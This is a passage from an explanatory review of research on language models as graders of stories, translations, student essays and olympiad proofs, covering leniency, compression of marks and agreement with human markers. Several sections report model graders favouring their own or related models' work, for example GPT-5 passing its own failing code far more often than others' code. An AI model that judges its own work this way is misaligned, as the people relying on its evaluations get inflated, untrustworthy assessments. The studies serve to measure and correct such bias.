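| Surprise | 3.20 / 3.07 | 4.77 / 4.90 | +0.26 |
| Creativity | 3.16 / 3.27 | 4.90 / 5.00 | −0.01 |
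| Elaboration | 3.17 / 3.54 | 4.86 / 5.00 | −0.23 |

Llama gave the machine stories significantly higher marks for all 11 qualities, while people did so for only two, authenticity and elaboration. The researchers conclude that Llama was strongly biased and call this self-preference. But Llama wrote none of the stories, so the result can only be evidence of a preference for machines or for their style.

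The bias is also smaller than the count of significant results suggests. For creativity, people and Llama preferred the machine stories by almost the same amount, but Llama's marks varied so little that a gap of 0.10 was significant. Across all 11 qualities the excess averages about 0.26 points. Llama's general leniency was a much bigger error, since it marked even the human stories about 1.3 points higher than people did. (The excess might have been larger on a longer scale. Llama gave every machine story full marks for six of the qualities, so it couldn't have gone any higher.)

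The comparison has other weaknesses. The two sets of stories answered different prompts, and only the machine stories had a set length of 200 to 500 words. Of the 115 raters, 105 were native Italian speakers, and the website offered each story in Italian and English. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who read them in Italian was reading a model's prose, which may have hidden differences that were plain in the original.

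Llama was also poor at ranking the human stories. Its Kendall rank correlation with the average human ratings was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. When there are no ties, this correlation is the share of pairs that two graders put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Each story had only about two human ratings, so the averages were noisy, which would lower all three figures. Llama also gave most of the stories full marks for surprise, so it hardly ranked them on that measure.

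### Sixty people and sixty models

*Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) found a larger gap. The researchers asked 60 people and 60 models to write stories of up to five sentences that included three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". There were four sets of words. After removing stories that were too short or too long, the researchers had 431 left.

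Two graduate psychology students with experience of creative writing served as the experts and marked all of them. Ninety-six non-experts marked 273 of the stories, with five ratings for each. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 also marked every story. These are the average marks for creativity, out of 5:

| Marked by | Human stories | Machine stories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | −1.25 |
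| Non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 | +1.20 |
| Model graders | 2.41 | 4.26 | +1.85 |

The model graders favour machine-written stories by 3.1 points relative to the experts and by 0.65 points relative to the non-experts. Graders favouring their own stories can't explain much of either gap, because even if all three were among the 60 writers, they would have written only a small share of the stories.

Ismayilzada and colleagues looked for features of the stories that predicted each group's marks. The experts gave higher marks to stories unlike the others written for the same words. The non-experts and the models gave such stories lower marks, and gave higher marks to stories with a greater number of different words. But the analysis didn't include who wrote each story, and human stories were more varied while machine stories were wordier. These features may therefore have predicted the marks partly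 because they distinguish human stories from machine stories.

The experts may also have disliked the machine stories because they read so many of them. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the machine stories, and their plots often involved magical transformations and mysterious deals. Someone who marked all 431 would soon have tired of the repetition, while non-experts, who read about 14 stories each on average, may have found the same plots fresh. If a model marks each story separately, repetition across the stories can't affect its marks.

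A dislike of machine writing could also have lowered the experts' marks, because they could usually tell which stories a machine had written. Nobody had told them, but when asked whether a person or a machine had written each story, they were right 94% of the time, compared with 81% for the non-experts and 71% for the models.

Expert and ordinary readers also disagreed in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), which had 28 readers with postgraduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers compare passages by people and models. When the models worked only from instructions and examples in the prompt, the odds that a trained reader would choose the human passage for its quality were nearly eight to one. The other readers tended to choose the machine's passage, but they hardly agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.08, compared with 0.41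 for the trained readers). In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people tended to find scientific texts clearer and more exciting after a model had revised them. A model grader that preferred such revisions would agree with the human judgments it was being compared with.

### Literary translations and Persian texts

Gerrits, van Noord and Guerberof Arenas (2026), in *Creativity Bias*, compared a model with professional literary translators. They took six short passages from poems, stories and thrillers, three in English and three in Russian. All six went into Dutch, and the English ones also into Catalan. Each had three versions: one by a professional, one by GPT-4o, and one in which a professional had corrected GPT-4o's draft. The professionals and GPT-5.2 then marked the errors in all 27 translations. Adding up the published counts gives these totals:

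| Translation by | Errors marked by professionals | Errors marked by GPT-5.2 | Errors marked by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 49 | 104 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, corrected by a professional | 80 | 110 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 157 | 109 | 48 |

GPT-5.2 marked nearly the same number of errors in all three versions, which was too many for the human translations and too few for the machine ones. Gerrits and colleagues describe this as a bias in favour of machine translation, but a grader that flagged a fixed number of phrases per passage would produce the same pattern without favouring machine translation. It would still be unfair to good translators, since most of its flags on their work would be false alarms.

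Some of the flags point to a preference for literal translation, which is a matter of style. The professionals praised 38 solutions, and GPT-5.2 marked 15 of them as errors. It also flagged a translator's use of the Dutch *eerste verdieping* ("first floor") for an American "second floor", although the two are the same storey. All three Dutch versions of one passage gave fifteen feet as five metres, and GPT-5.2 marked them all as wrong, including GPT-4o's, so these flags did not depend on who had written the translation.

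The sample is small, and the professionals who marked the errors had also produced the human translations, so they may have favoured their own work too. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 both come from OpenAI, so it is impossible to separate a preference for related models from a preference for machine translation in general.

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, compared how closely models agree with people when scoring human and machine writing in Persian. They collected 100 short literary texts by people and 100 by GPT-3.5, often only a sentence long. Five people and seven models, including GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored them all. The average rank correlation between models and people was lower on the machine texts than on the human texts for creativity (0.20 against 0.34) and emotion (0.09 against 0.20). For originality, it was 0.40 on both.

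The models were worse at ranking the machine texts for some qualities, perhaps because those texts were more alike. This isn't evidence that the models favoured them, since rank correlation doesn't measure leniency.

### Do models favour their own work?

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show in *Who Judges Matters* that it can be badly misleading to test for self-preference by checking whether a model gives its own work higher marks than it gives other models' work. They had models from four open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) choose between the four families' answers to 194 prompts. No model judged its own answers, so the study measured preference for other models in the same family. A win counted as 1, a loss as 0 and a tie as 0.5.

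The right way to measure a grader's bias towards its own model family is to compare its scores for that family's answers with other graders' scores for the same answers. By this measure, the Yi and Qwen graders each favoured their own family by 0.076. The Yi grader gave Yi's answers an average of 0.497, while the three other graders gave them 0.421. The Qwen grader gave Qwen's answers 0.620, while the other graders gave them 0.544. Comparing one grader's scores across families is misleading because the answers differ in quality. On that comparison, the Yi grader appears impartial, with 0.497 for Yi and 0.501 for the other families, although Yi's answers were the weakest of the four. The Qwen grader appears heavily biased, with 0.620 for Qwen and 0.460 for the rest, although the other graders also rated Qwen's answers highly.

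All four families did so, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points. The effect didn't shrink when Awuni and colleagues took account of which answers two human annotators preferred. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) used the same kind of comparison on medical answers. Every model ranked its own answer higher than outside models did, and it favoured answers by related models by about the same amount.

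Tasks with known answers give a stricter test because the answers can be checked objectively. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models preferred their own answers more often, but much of this preference was justified because their answers were better. Harmful self-preference, where a model prefers its own wrong answer, was most common on questions the model had answered badly.

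In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge whether code would pass specific tests, then ran the tests to check their judgments. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own code on 38% of the tests the code failed, compared with about 2% for code by unrelated models.

That twentyfold difference overstates the bias. GPT-5 failed few tests, and Pombal and colleagues found that strong models' mistakes are harder to spot. A model that misunderstood a problem when writing the code will probably misunderstand it again when marking. But on tests that both GPT-5 and one of three comparison models failed, GPT-5 was 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own code as the other model's, so harder tests can't explain the whole difference.

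Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) addressed the same objection in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They compared how a model votes when its own answer is wrong with how it votes when another model's answer is wrong. After this correction, only 51% of the examples in earlier studies remained statistically significant, but they accounted for 89.6% of the total self-preference.

Not all models favour their own answers. The 12 models checked medical answers against written criteria, and a majority vote of five models served as the reference. GPT-5 was about one and a half times as likely to overlook failures in its own answers as in unrelated models' answers. Llama 4 Maverick was stricter with its own answers, overlooking 17% of its own failures and 24% of other models'. *UDA* (2025) also found that some models overrated their own answers and others underrated them, with differences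 from −38% to +90% on one set of questions.

Al Rabeyah, Góes and colleagues found no self-preference in four models from 2023 and 2024 (*Do LLMs Agree on the Creativity Evaluation of Alternative Uses?*). The models suggested unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a paperclip, and then scored or ranked all the suggestions. They were asked to keep each suggestion to about five words, which leaves little room for a model's style.

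### Is familiarity the cause?

In 2024, Koki Wataoka, Tsubasa Takahashi and Ryokan Ri proposed that models favour text that is familiar to them, in the sense that they find it easy to predict. The usual measure is *perplexity*. If a text has $N$ tokens, and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the $i$-th token after reading the ones before it, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \frac{1}{(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N)^{1/N}}$$

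A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model, because the model wrote it by picking likely tokens. Low perplexity could account for all three claims, since similar text is predictable to related models, and people can also write predictable prose.

The best support for familiarity as an explanation comes from Awuni and colleagues. Answers by models related to the grader had a typical perplexity of about 2 for that grader, compared with about 4 for other answers. When they added this difference in predictability to their statistical model, the estimated preference for related models' answers fell by 61%. They don't claim that familiarity causes 61% of the bias, because something else could make an answer both easier to predict and more appealing. They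 also measured only the first 400 characters of each answer.

Llama's marks for the 200 stories fit the same explanation. It tended to give higher marks to stories it found more predictable, for all 11 qualities, even novelty and originality. But people also tended to give slightly higher marks to predictable stories, so some of this may be a reasonable preference for readable prose.

Other results suggest that familiarity is at most part of the cause. Pombal and colleagues looked only at the quarter of outputs most predictable to each grader, where self-preference should disappear if familiarity fully explains it. It did disappear for simple instructions such as "no commas", but with code the graders were still about one and a half times as likely to overlook failures in their own work. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a grader choosing between English and Chinese answers favoured English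 even when the two were equally predictable.

In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng suggested another cause, which is that models recognise their own work. Pombal and colleagues asked nine models whether they had written each output. The models overlooked failures in their own code 1.88 times as often as in unrelated code when they recognised it as theirs, but only 0.72 times as often when they didn't. This fits the theory, but a model might also be more likely to claim code as its own because it rates it highly.

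Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tried to eliminate style as a factor. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing who had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average marks. But the average self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the graders, and left out two models that gave nearly everything the same marks.

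Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against familiarity as the explanation, because each model had a characteristic taste and should have found its own selections the most familiar. That conclusion seems too strong, because no model had written the sentences it chose and the researchers shuffled their order, so a model's own selections may have been no easier for it to predict than another's. The result fits the idea that self-preference depends on style. Some models still leaned towards their own selections and others away from them, which the average hides.

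In a second experiment, the researchers described a selection to the models as "your own selection" or as coming from "another language model", whether or not that was true. The models gave marks 0.43 points higher when the selection was labelled as their own. On research proposals, the "own" label raised overall marks by 0.20 points out of 10 but lowered marks for feasibility.

Hiding the author's identity should prevent this effect, but it won't remove a preference that comes from the text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, the models favoured their own medical answers even when the writers' names were hidden, and revealing the names slightly reduced the bias. Testing whether familiarity causes the bias would require making the same work easier or harder for a grader to predict without changing its quality. Awuni and colleagues recommend this as the next experiment.

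## Do models inflate the marks of student essays?

Models usually give weak essays higher marks than people do, and strong essays lower marks. These errors can cancel out, so a model's average mark can be close to the human average despite both. Whether models inflate marks on average depends on the model, the prompt and the essays, and many recent models mark slightly lower than people do.

Some systems agree with teachers about as well as teachers agree with each other. The best evidence for this comes from systems that compare essays in pairs or learn from thousands of human-marked essays.

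### Fifty bioscience essays

*Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) tested how two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, marked 50 first-year bioscience essays from a UK university. The essays were about 1,500 words long, and the researchers chose them to cover a wide range of marks. One academic had marked each essay out of 100 on seven criteria, including content, organisation and presentation. The overall mark was a weighted average of the seven.

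Both versions marked the essays under four conditions. The table compares their average overall marks with the human average of 66.1.

| What the model received | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| The rubric and one essay | +1.2 | −3.6 |
| The rubric and all the essays in turn, in one chat | +7.1 | +7.3 |
| Human marks as well | +2 to +4 | +2 to +4 |
| Human marks and comments as well | +5.2 | +2 to +4 |

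The models' average was higher than the human one in all but one case, although the difference of 1.2 wasn't statistically significant. Marking all the essays in one chat raised GPT-5.1 Instant's average by 11 points, with the same rubric and essays. Kay and colleagues suggest the marks may have drifted upwards as the chat went on, but they didn't test this. Most of the inflation therefore seems to have come from how the essays were given to the models.

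Both models used a narrower range of marks than the human markers in all four conditions and on all seven criteria. According to Kay and colleagues' statistical model, ChatGPT would give about 66 to an essay that a person had given 50, and about 67 to an essay that a person had given 80, so a difference of 30 marks would shrink to about one.

The models marked consistently, but their marks bore little relation to the human ones. When they re-marked 15 of the essays five times, their overall marks for an essay typically varied by only about two points.

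Some of this may be regression to the mean, which would also affect a second human marker's marks. If two markers use the same range and their marks have a correlation of $r$, then the expected second mark for an essay first marked $x$ is

$$\bar x + r(x - \bar x)$$

where $\bar x$ is the average. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, cite correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between first and second markers on UK psychology degrees. If bioscience markers agreed only as well as the worst of those, a second person would give the essay marked 50 about 8.5 points more and the essay marked 80 about 7.4 points less. Regression to the mean could then explain a little over half of the compression, and with better human agreement it would explain much less.

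In Cardiff University's *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education* (2026), the largest average gap between ChatGPT's marks and people's was 16.1, and the largest gap on an individual essay was 40, but both figures are for single criteria. GPT-4o's marks for content were 16.1 points too high on average when it marked the essays in one chat, and the gap of 40 was in one essay's mark for organisation. Overall marks for individual essays ranged from 24 points too low to 21 too high, which is still enough to move a student by two degree classes.

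### Degree classes at three universities

Corsi and colleagues tested three newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on a larger collection of 761 psychology essays and exam answers from 125 students at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan universities. They tried 27 prompts with each model on a fifth of the essays and kept the one that gave the smallest errors. They first published the results in OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a report from a Cambridge-led project.

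UK universities award a First for 70 and above, an upper second for 60 to 69, a lower second for 50 to 59 and a Third for 40 to 49. Marks below 40 fail. The table shows how often a weighted average of the three models' marks fell in the same class as the human mark. It also gives an estimate of how often a marker would match the human's class by giving every essay an upper second. The estimate uses the published averages and standard deviations and assumes marks follow a bell curve.

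| University | Human average (standard deviation) | Classes matched by models | Classes matched by giving all upper seconds | Models' rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 68.0 (8.6) | 63% | about 42% | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 62.6 (6.8) | 53% | about 51% | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 62.5 (11.2) | 35% | about 34% | 0.36 |

At Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan, the models did hardly better at assigning classes than someone who gave every essay an upper second. The rank correlations show that the models could partly distinguish better essays from worse ones, but this rarely helped them choose the right class. Cambridge's rank correlation of 0.65 is much stronger, and is well within the range that Corsi and colleagues cite for pairs of human markers. Nottingham's is near the bottom of that range and Manchester Metropolitan's is below it.

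It isn't clear why the universities differ. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* suggests that the models did best at Cambridge because its marks had the narrowest range, but Nottingham's marks had a smaller standard deviation. Manchester Metropolitan's marks also had a wide range, which should have made its essays easier to rank, yet the models did worst there. The type of work may matter more. Cambridge's essays all came from invigilated exams, Manchester Metropolitan's were all coursework, and Nottingham's were a mixture, but three universities are too few to settle the question.

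All three models compressed the marks at all three universities, with spreads from 47% of the human spread (Gemini at Cambridge) to 82% (Claude at Nottingham). This happened even though the chosen prompts told each model how common the different grades were, and GPT-5.4's prompt also warned it against bunching marks in the middle. Averaging the three models' marks didn't help, because all three made the same error.

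These models didn't inflate marks overall. On average, they matched the human marks for essays that people marked in the upper 50s to low 60s, but they marked better essays too low and worse essays too high. The human averages were 62.5 or more, so a typical essay got about the same mark as people gave it, or slightly less.

### Short essays and long ones

Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, tested six models on three sets of essays. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini, Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 Scout. Two of the sets came from the ASAP collection of American school essays, and the third, DREsS, contains essays by undergraduates learning English. These are the quadratic weighted kappas:

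| Essays | Scale | Between two people | Between models and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP task 1 (1,783 essays) | 1–6 | 0.72 | 0.01 to 0.30 |
| ASAP task 7 (1,569 essays) | 0–12 | 0.72 | 0.04 to 0.20 |
| DREsS (1,917 essays) | 3–15 | – | 0.12 to 0.34 |

Some models ranked the essays more accurately than you would expect from these figures. On ASAP task 1, Llama 3 had a kappa of 0.30 but a Pearson correlation of 0.57. Newer models weren't reliably better, and GPT-5 mini had a lower kappa than GPT-4.1 on two of the three sets.

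Mathew and colleagues found, as is usual, that models' marks covered a narrower range than people's, and then read the essays on which the two disagreed most. Many of the essays that the models had overrated were short and undeveloped but readable, and the models gave them credit for answering the question. Essays that people gave full marks often contained small spelling or punctuation mistakes. People had overlooked these mistakes, while the models mentioned them in their feedback and took marks off.

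Compression alone, meaning a tendency to pull marks towards the middle, could produce much of this apparent preference for short, tidy essays. People gave long essays higher marks, so any grader that compresses marks will tend to overrate short essays and underrate long ones.

Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, give figures that help separate the two explanations. They had 18 open-weight models, most from 2026, mark 1,000 school essays on a scale of 1 to 6. The essays came from ASAP 2.0, a newer collection than the one Mathew and colleagues used. The typical model marked the shortest fifth 0.52 points too high and the longest fifth 0.78 points too low. The correlation between marks and length was 0.73 for people and 0.42 for the typical model.

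However, the typical model's marks had a correlation of only 0.53 with the human marks, which had a correlation of 0.73 with length. If the model's errors were unrelated to length, its marks should have a correlation with length of about 0.53 × 0.73 = 0.39, close to the actual 0.42. So the models probably didn't favour short essays over long ones with the same human mark. Their marks probably followed length less closely than the human marks did because the two sets of marks agreed only moderately. The human marks may have given too much credit for length.

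In the psychology essays, by contrast, the models gave higher marks to longer essays, while length made little difference to the human marks. University essays usually have a word limit, so length may be a weaker sign of a student's ability than it is in a school test.

Rangel and Davalos also give the clearest example of a misleading average. Kimi-K2.6, a large Chinese model, marked only 0.01 points below people on average, but its marks, like those of all the other models, were less spread out than people's. Across the 18 models, 97% of marks were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of human marks. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that people had given a 6, and 2.15 to essays that people had given a 1. Based on how well human raters agree on this collection, a second person would have given those essays about 5.2 and 1.5 on average.

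The 18 models' average marks ranged from 0.49 points below the human average to 0.28 above, and 12 were below. These results, like Sunkavalli's for twelve models, give little reason to call language models in general harsh or generous.

### Commercial products

Many teachers use commercial products rather than writing their own prompts. For *Popular AI essay graders often disagree with humans, and each other*, Todd Feathers ran 100 school essays through the free versions of two such products, Grammarly and Writable. The essays came from PERSUADE 2.0, a collection in which two experts marked every essay from 1 to 6 and a third settled any disagreements.

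Grammarly gave 25 out of 100 to one essay that the experts had marked 2, and 73 to another. Writable ranked the two essays in the opposite order, giving the first 12.06 out of 18 and the second 6.96. Both products' average marks mostly rose with the experts' marks, but Grammarly's average was lower for essays the experts had marked 3 than for those they had marked 2. Writable had an advantage because Feathers could give it the essay question but couldn't give it to Grammarly.

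The experts marked students still learning English 29% lower than other students, Grammarly marked them 28% lower and Writable 14% lower. Writable's gap may be smaller because its marks are compressed, which shrinks the gap between any two groups whose averages differ, rather than because it is fairer. The percentages are also hard to compare because the products use different scales, and only 26 of the essays were by students learning English.

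### Systems that come close to a second marker

The strongest models that Rangel and Davalos tested did much better than the open-weight ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had a kappa of 0.748 with the human marks and Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.734, while two people typically reach 0.745 with each other. These results are promising but need a larger test, because the models marked only 50 essays. The 95% interval for Fable 5.1 runs from 0.59 to 0.85 and overlaps with the intervals for the best open-weight models.

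The largest body of favourable evidence comes from *comparative judgement*, in which software turns many pairwise comparisons into a scale. Judges only pick the better essay in each pair, so they have no range of marks to compress. No More Marking, a British company that runs these assessments for schools, first tried having models give marks, but switched to comparisons after finding that the models made baffling errors.

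No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports on about 70,000 pieces by pupils in Years 7 to 9 (roughly ages 11 to 14) at 177 UK secondary schools. Teachers made 133,983 comparisons, and the AI agreed with 83% of them. The company, which doesn't name the model, says teachers typically agree with each other about as often. In English trials reported by Research Schools Network, agreement was slightly lower for AI (80% to 85%) than for teachers (85% to 90%).

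Most of the disagreements were about pieces of similar quality. On a scale running from about 300 to 700 points, half of the disagreements involved pieces no more than 15 points apart, and only 324 involved pieces more than 80 points apart. But most of the schools had followed No More Marking's advice to leave 90% of the judging to AI, so the scale mostly reflected the AI's choices. A teacher who disagreed with the AI about two pieces far apart on that scale was therefore likely to look wrong. No More Marking examined the biggest disagreements and concluded that the teachers had made the mistakes, in one case because of handwriting that was hard to read. An independent panel of teachers would be a better check, because No More Marking sells the service.

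The method has improved quickly. In an early 2025 test by No More Marking with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 23% of the model's decisions changed when the two stories swapped places. Since then, cheaper models have let the company have each piece judged many times, which helps remove inconsistent decisions. According to No More Marking's *Solving marking at scale!* (2026), the main remaining problem is transcription. The AI sometimes improves a child's writing while transcribing the handwriting, and then judges the improved version.

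New Zealand uses a different kind of system to mark a national writing test. ClearPoint (2026), a technical review, describes it as a DeBERTa model with guardrails based on larger language models. DeBERTa is a much smaller language model than those behind chatbots, and New Zealand trained it for this test on human-marked scripts. It scores each piece of writing from 0 to 4 for accuracy, content, language and structure.

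*NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review* (Dong and Darr, 2026) compared a model's marks with human marks on 32,406 pieces of writing from 2026. The model was slightly harsher on average than the human markers, who hadn't seen its marks. For the total out of 16, kappa was 0.872, and 84.5% of the model's marks were within one point of the human mark.

The sample wasn't representative, because it consisted of scripts the model was unsure about, scripts near the grade boundaries, and scripts marked 1 or 4. The uncertain scripts probably made agreement look worse than it was overall, while the extreme marks may have raised kappa by widening the range. Even so, these results are far better than any general-purpose model achieved on the university essays.

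Trained systems can also do well in other languages. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) reports that automated scorers of French certification exams outperformed human raters on every measure.

### What this means near a grade boundary

Inflation and compression have different effects on students near a boundary, and they can partly cancel each other out. Suppose the average human mark is 65 and a model halves each essay's distance from the average. If it also adds $d$ points to every mark, an essay worth $x$ gets

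$$y = 65 + d + 0.5(x - 65)$$

The table shows the mark an essay would need from people to reach each class with the model, ignoring random errors.

| Model's average, compared with people | For a First (70) | For an upper second (60) | To pass (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points higher | 69 | 49 | 9 |
| The same | 75 | 55 | 15 |
| 3 points lower | 81 | 61 | 21 |

A student who deserves 72 gets a First only from the lenient model, because its inflation offsets the compression. A student who deserves 35 should fail but passes with all three models. Subtracting 3 points from every mark would correct the lenient model's average, but students who deserve between 70 and 74 would then lose their Firsts. The severe model most resembles the graders in the psychology study, whose marks matched those given by people in the upper 50s to low 60s.

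OpRaise concludes that AI marking is least accurate at the boundaries between a First and an upper second and between a pass and a fail. But compressing marks towards the middle of the range causes larger errors at the extremes. A student who deserves 90 loses more marks than one who deserves 72 but still gets a First, while the student who deserves 72 may drop to an upper second.

Real marks also contain errors in both directions. In the psychology study, the average gap between models and people was 5.2 points at Cambridge and Nottingham and 8.3 at Manchester Metropolitan, while most degree classes are only ten points wide. Asking the same model to re-mark an essay would rarely change the result, because the models repeated their exact mark for 84% to 99% of essays. But the three models gave an essay the same class only 56% of the time.

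New Zealand deals with this by having people mark scripts near the pass boundary, according to *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments* by the New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA). People also mark any script for which the model's confidence is low. In May 2025, according to NZQA, they marked the work of 20,128 students, more than 36% of those who took the test. Dong and Darr found that the model agreed well with people near the boundaries and suggest reviewing how much of this checking is necessary.

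The same safeguard would work less well with a model that strongly compresses marks, because the check covers only scripts that the model places near the boundary. In the example above, the lenient model gives 53 to an essay that deserves 35, and nobody would check that essay because 53 is a comfortable pass.

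## How well do models grade mathematics and science?

Models check final answers almost without error, and on routine written exams, some agree with a human grader about as closely as a second human would. Olympiad proofs are harder for them to grade. Weaker models tend to give flawed proofs too many points, strict instructions can make strong models reject sound proofs, and even the better graders award partial credit unreliably.

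### From final answers to proofs

Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, tested how well models grade final answers and proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the final answers in 800 solutions to olympiad problems with the known answers, and agreed with people on 791 of them. But when models sorted 1,000 proofs into four grades without seeing a correct solution, the most accurate, OpenAI's o3, chose the right grade only 54% of the time.

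A grader checking a final answer only has to decide whether two expressions mean the same thing. Grading a proof requires finding the first step that doesn't follow and judging how much it matters. An arithmetic slip may lose one point out of seven if the rest of the argument still holds, while a false claim near the start may leave nothing that deserves credit. The grader also has to accept a sound proof that uses a method missing from the mark scheme.

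Suppose students have to prove that $n^3 - n$ is a multiple of 6 for every positive whole number $n$. The mark scheme gives 3 points for the factorisation $n^3 - n = (n-1)n(n+1)$, 2 for explaining why this product is even, and 2 for explaining why it is a multiple of 3. One student factorises the expression, works out that it equals 6, 24 and 60 for $n$ = 2, 3 and 4, and concludes that it is always a multiple of 6. Another student writes

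$$n^3 - n = (n-1)n(n+1) = 6\binom{n+1}{3}$$

and points out that the last factor is a whole number, because it counts the ways to choose three things from $n+1$.

The first student checked three cases without proving the rest, so an expert would give only the 3 points for the factorisation. The second proof is complete and earns 7, although it never mentions even numbers or multiples of 3. One model grader might fill in the first student's missing explanation of why three consecutive numbers always multiply to a multiple of 6, while another might look only for the steps in the mark scheme.

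| | Expert | Grader that fills gaps | Grader that follows the scheme literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that checks three cases | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Proof by counting choices | 7 | 7 | 3 |

The first grader marks the flawed proof too high, and the second marks the unfamiliar one too low. Each grader gives both proofs the same mark, so neither can tell them apart.

### Inflated marks on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

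Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, had eleven models attempt the six proof problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each model tried every problem four times, which gave 264 solutions, and two experienced judges marked each solution out of 7. Three models then marked them too, using the mark scheme, a correct solution and an example of a marked one. These are average totals out of 42:

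| Solutions by | Human judges | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 | 19.3 | 13.8 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 7.1 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 11.1 |
| All eleven models | 4.6 | 18.7 | 17.5 | 9.4 |

o3-mini and Claude 3.7 often gave points for wrong or unjustified steps. o3-mini gave its highest total to QwQ, an Alibaba model that the judges placed near the bottom, perhaps because QwQ's solutions were simple and easy to follow.

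Some inflation was unavoidable. The judges gave most solutions a score at or near 0, the minimum, so almost any grading mistake on those solutions would raise the average. But o3-mini also gave its own solutions, which were the worst, 19.5 points and the best solutions only 18.4, so it could hardly tell good work from bad. o4-mini was much more accurate and scored the best solutions almost exactly as the judges did, though its average was still twice theirs. It also favoured solutions from OpenAI's models, its own family, giving them 41% more points by Petrov and colleagues' estimate.

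### Average scores and single proofs

Luong and colleagues at Google DeepMind built IMO-GradingBench from 1,000 machine-written solutions to 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Experts had marked each solution from 0 to 7. The grading model is given only the problem and the solution, and chooses one of four grades: correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect.

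The five models that Luong and colleagues tested chose the right grade out of four between 44% and 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. When the grades were converted into points, the smallest average error was about 1.3 out of 7. Even a perfect grader would be off by about 0.3 points, because there are only four grades for eight possible marks.

A model that writes good proofs isn't necessarily better at grading them. The version of Gemini Deep Think that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO earned 66% of the points on a set of 30 hard problems, while o3 earned 21%. When the two models graded proofs, o3 chose the right grade slightly more often, 54% of the time against 50%, but Deep Think's errors were a little smaller.

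Luong and colleagues' own automatic grader, ProofAutoGrader, looks far more accurate. It is Gemini 2.5 Pro given a reference solution and grading guidelines. Its scores for 14 models correlated with the experts' scores at 0.96 on 30 easier problems and 0.93 on the 30 hard ones. But each score is an average over 30 problems, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The models also ranged from very weak (3% of the points on the hard problems) to strong (66%), which makes them easy to rank. Across 170 of Google DeepMind's internal systems, the correlation was 0.87.

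*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) also reports close agreement between automatic and expert scores. The experts marked one full set of proofs by Gemini 2.5 Pro and one by Gemini 3 Pro without knowing the automatic scores. These results support using such a grader to compare AI systems, but they are much weaker evidence that it can mark a single proof. Luong and colleagues looked at individual solutions and found that ProofAutoGrader sometimes missed serious logical errors or marked down correct but unconventional proofs. They recommend that people check individual marks.

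Partial credit seems particularly difficult for models to assign. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) studied 90 solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro and solutions to the 2025 olympiads. Models could reliably flag wrong solutions, including subtly wrong ones, but misjudged how many points a partly correct solution deserved.

### With and without a reference solution

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how much reference material affects models' grading. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA olympiad and planted errors in most of them, such as a logical gap or a theorem applied where it doesn't hold. Experts marked the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. Models marked them once with a correct solution and the mark scheme, and once with only the problem and the solution being marked.

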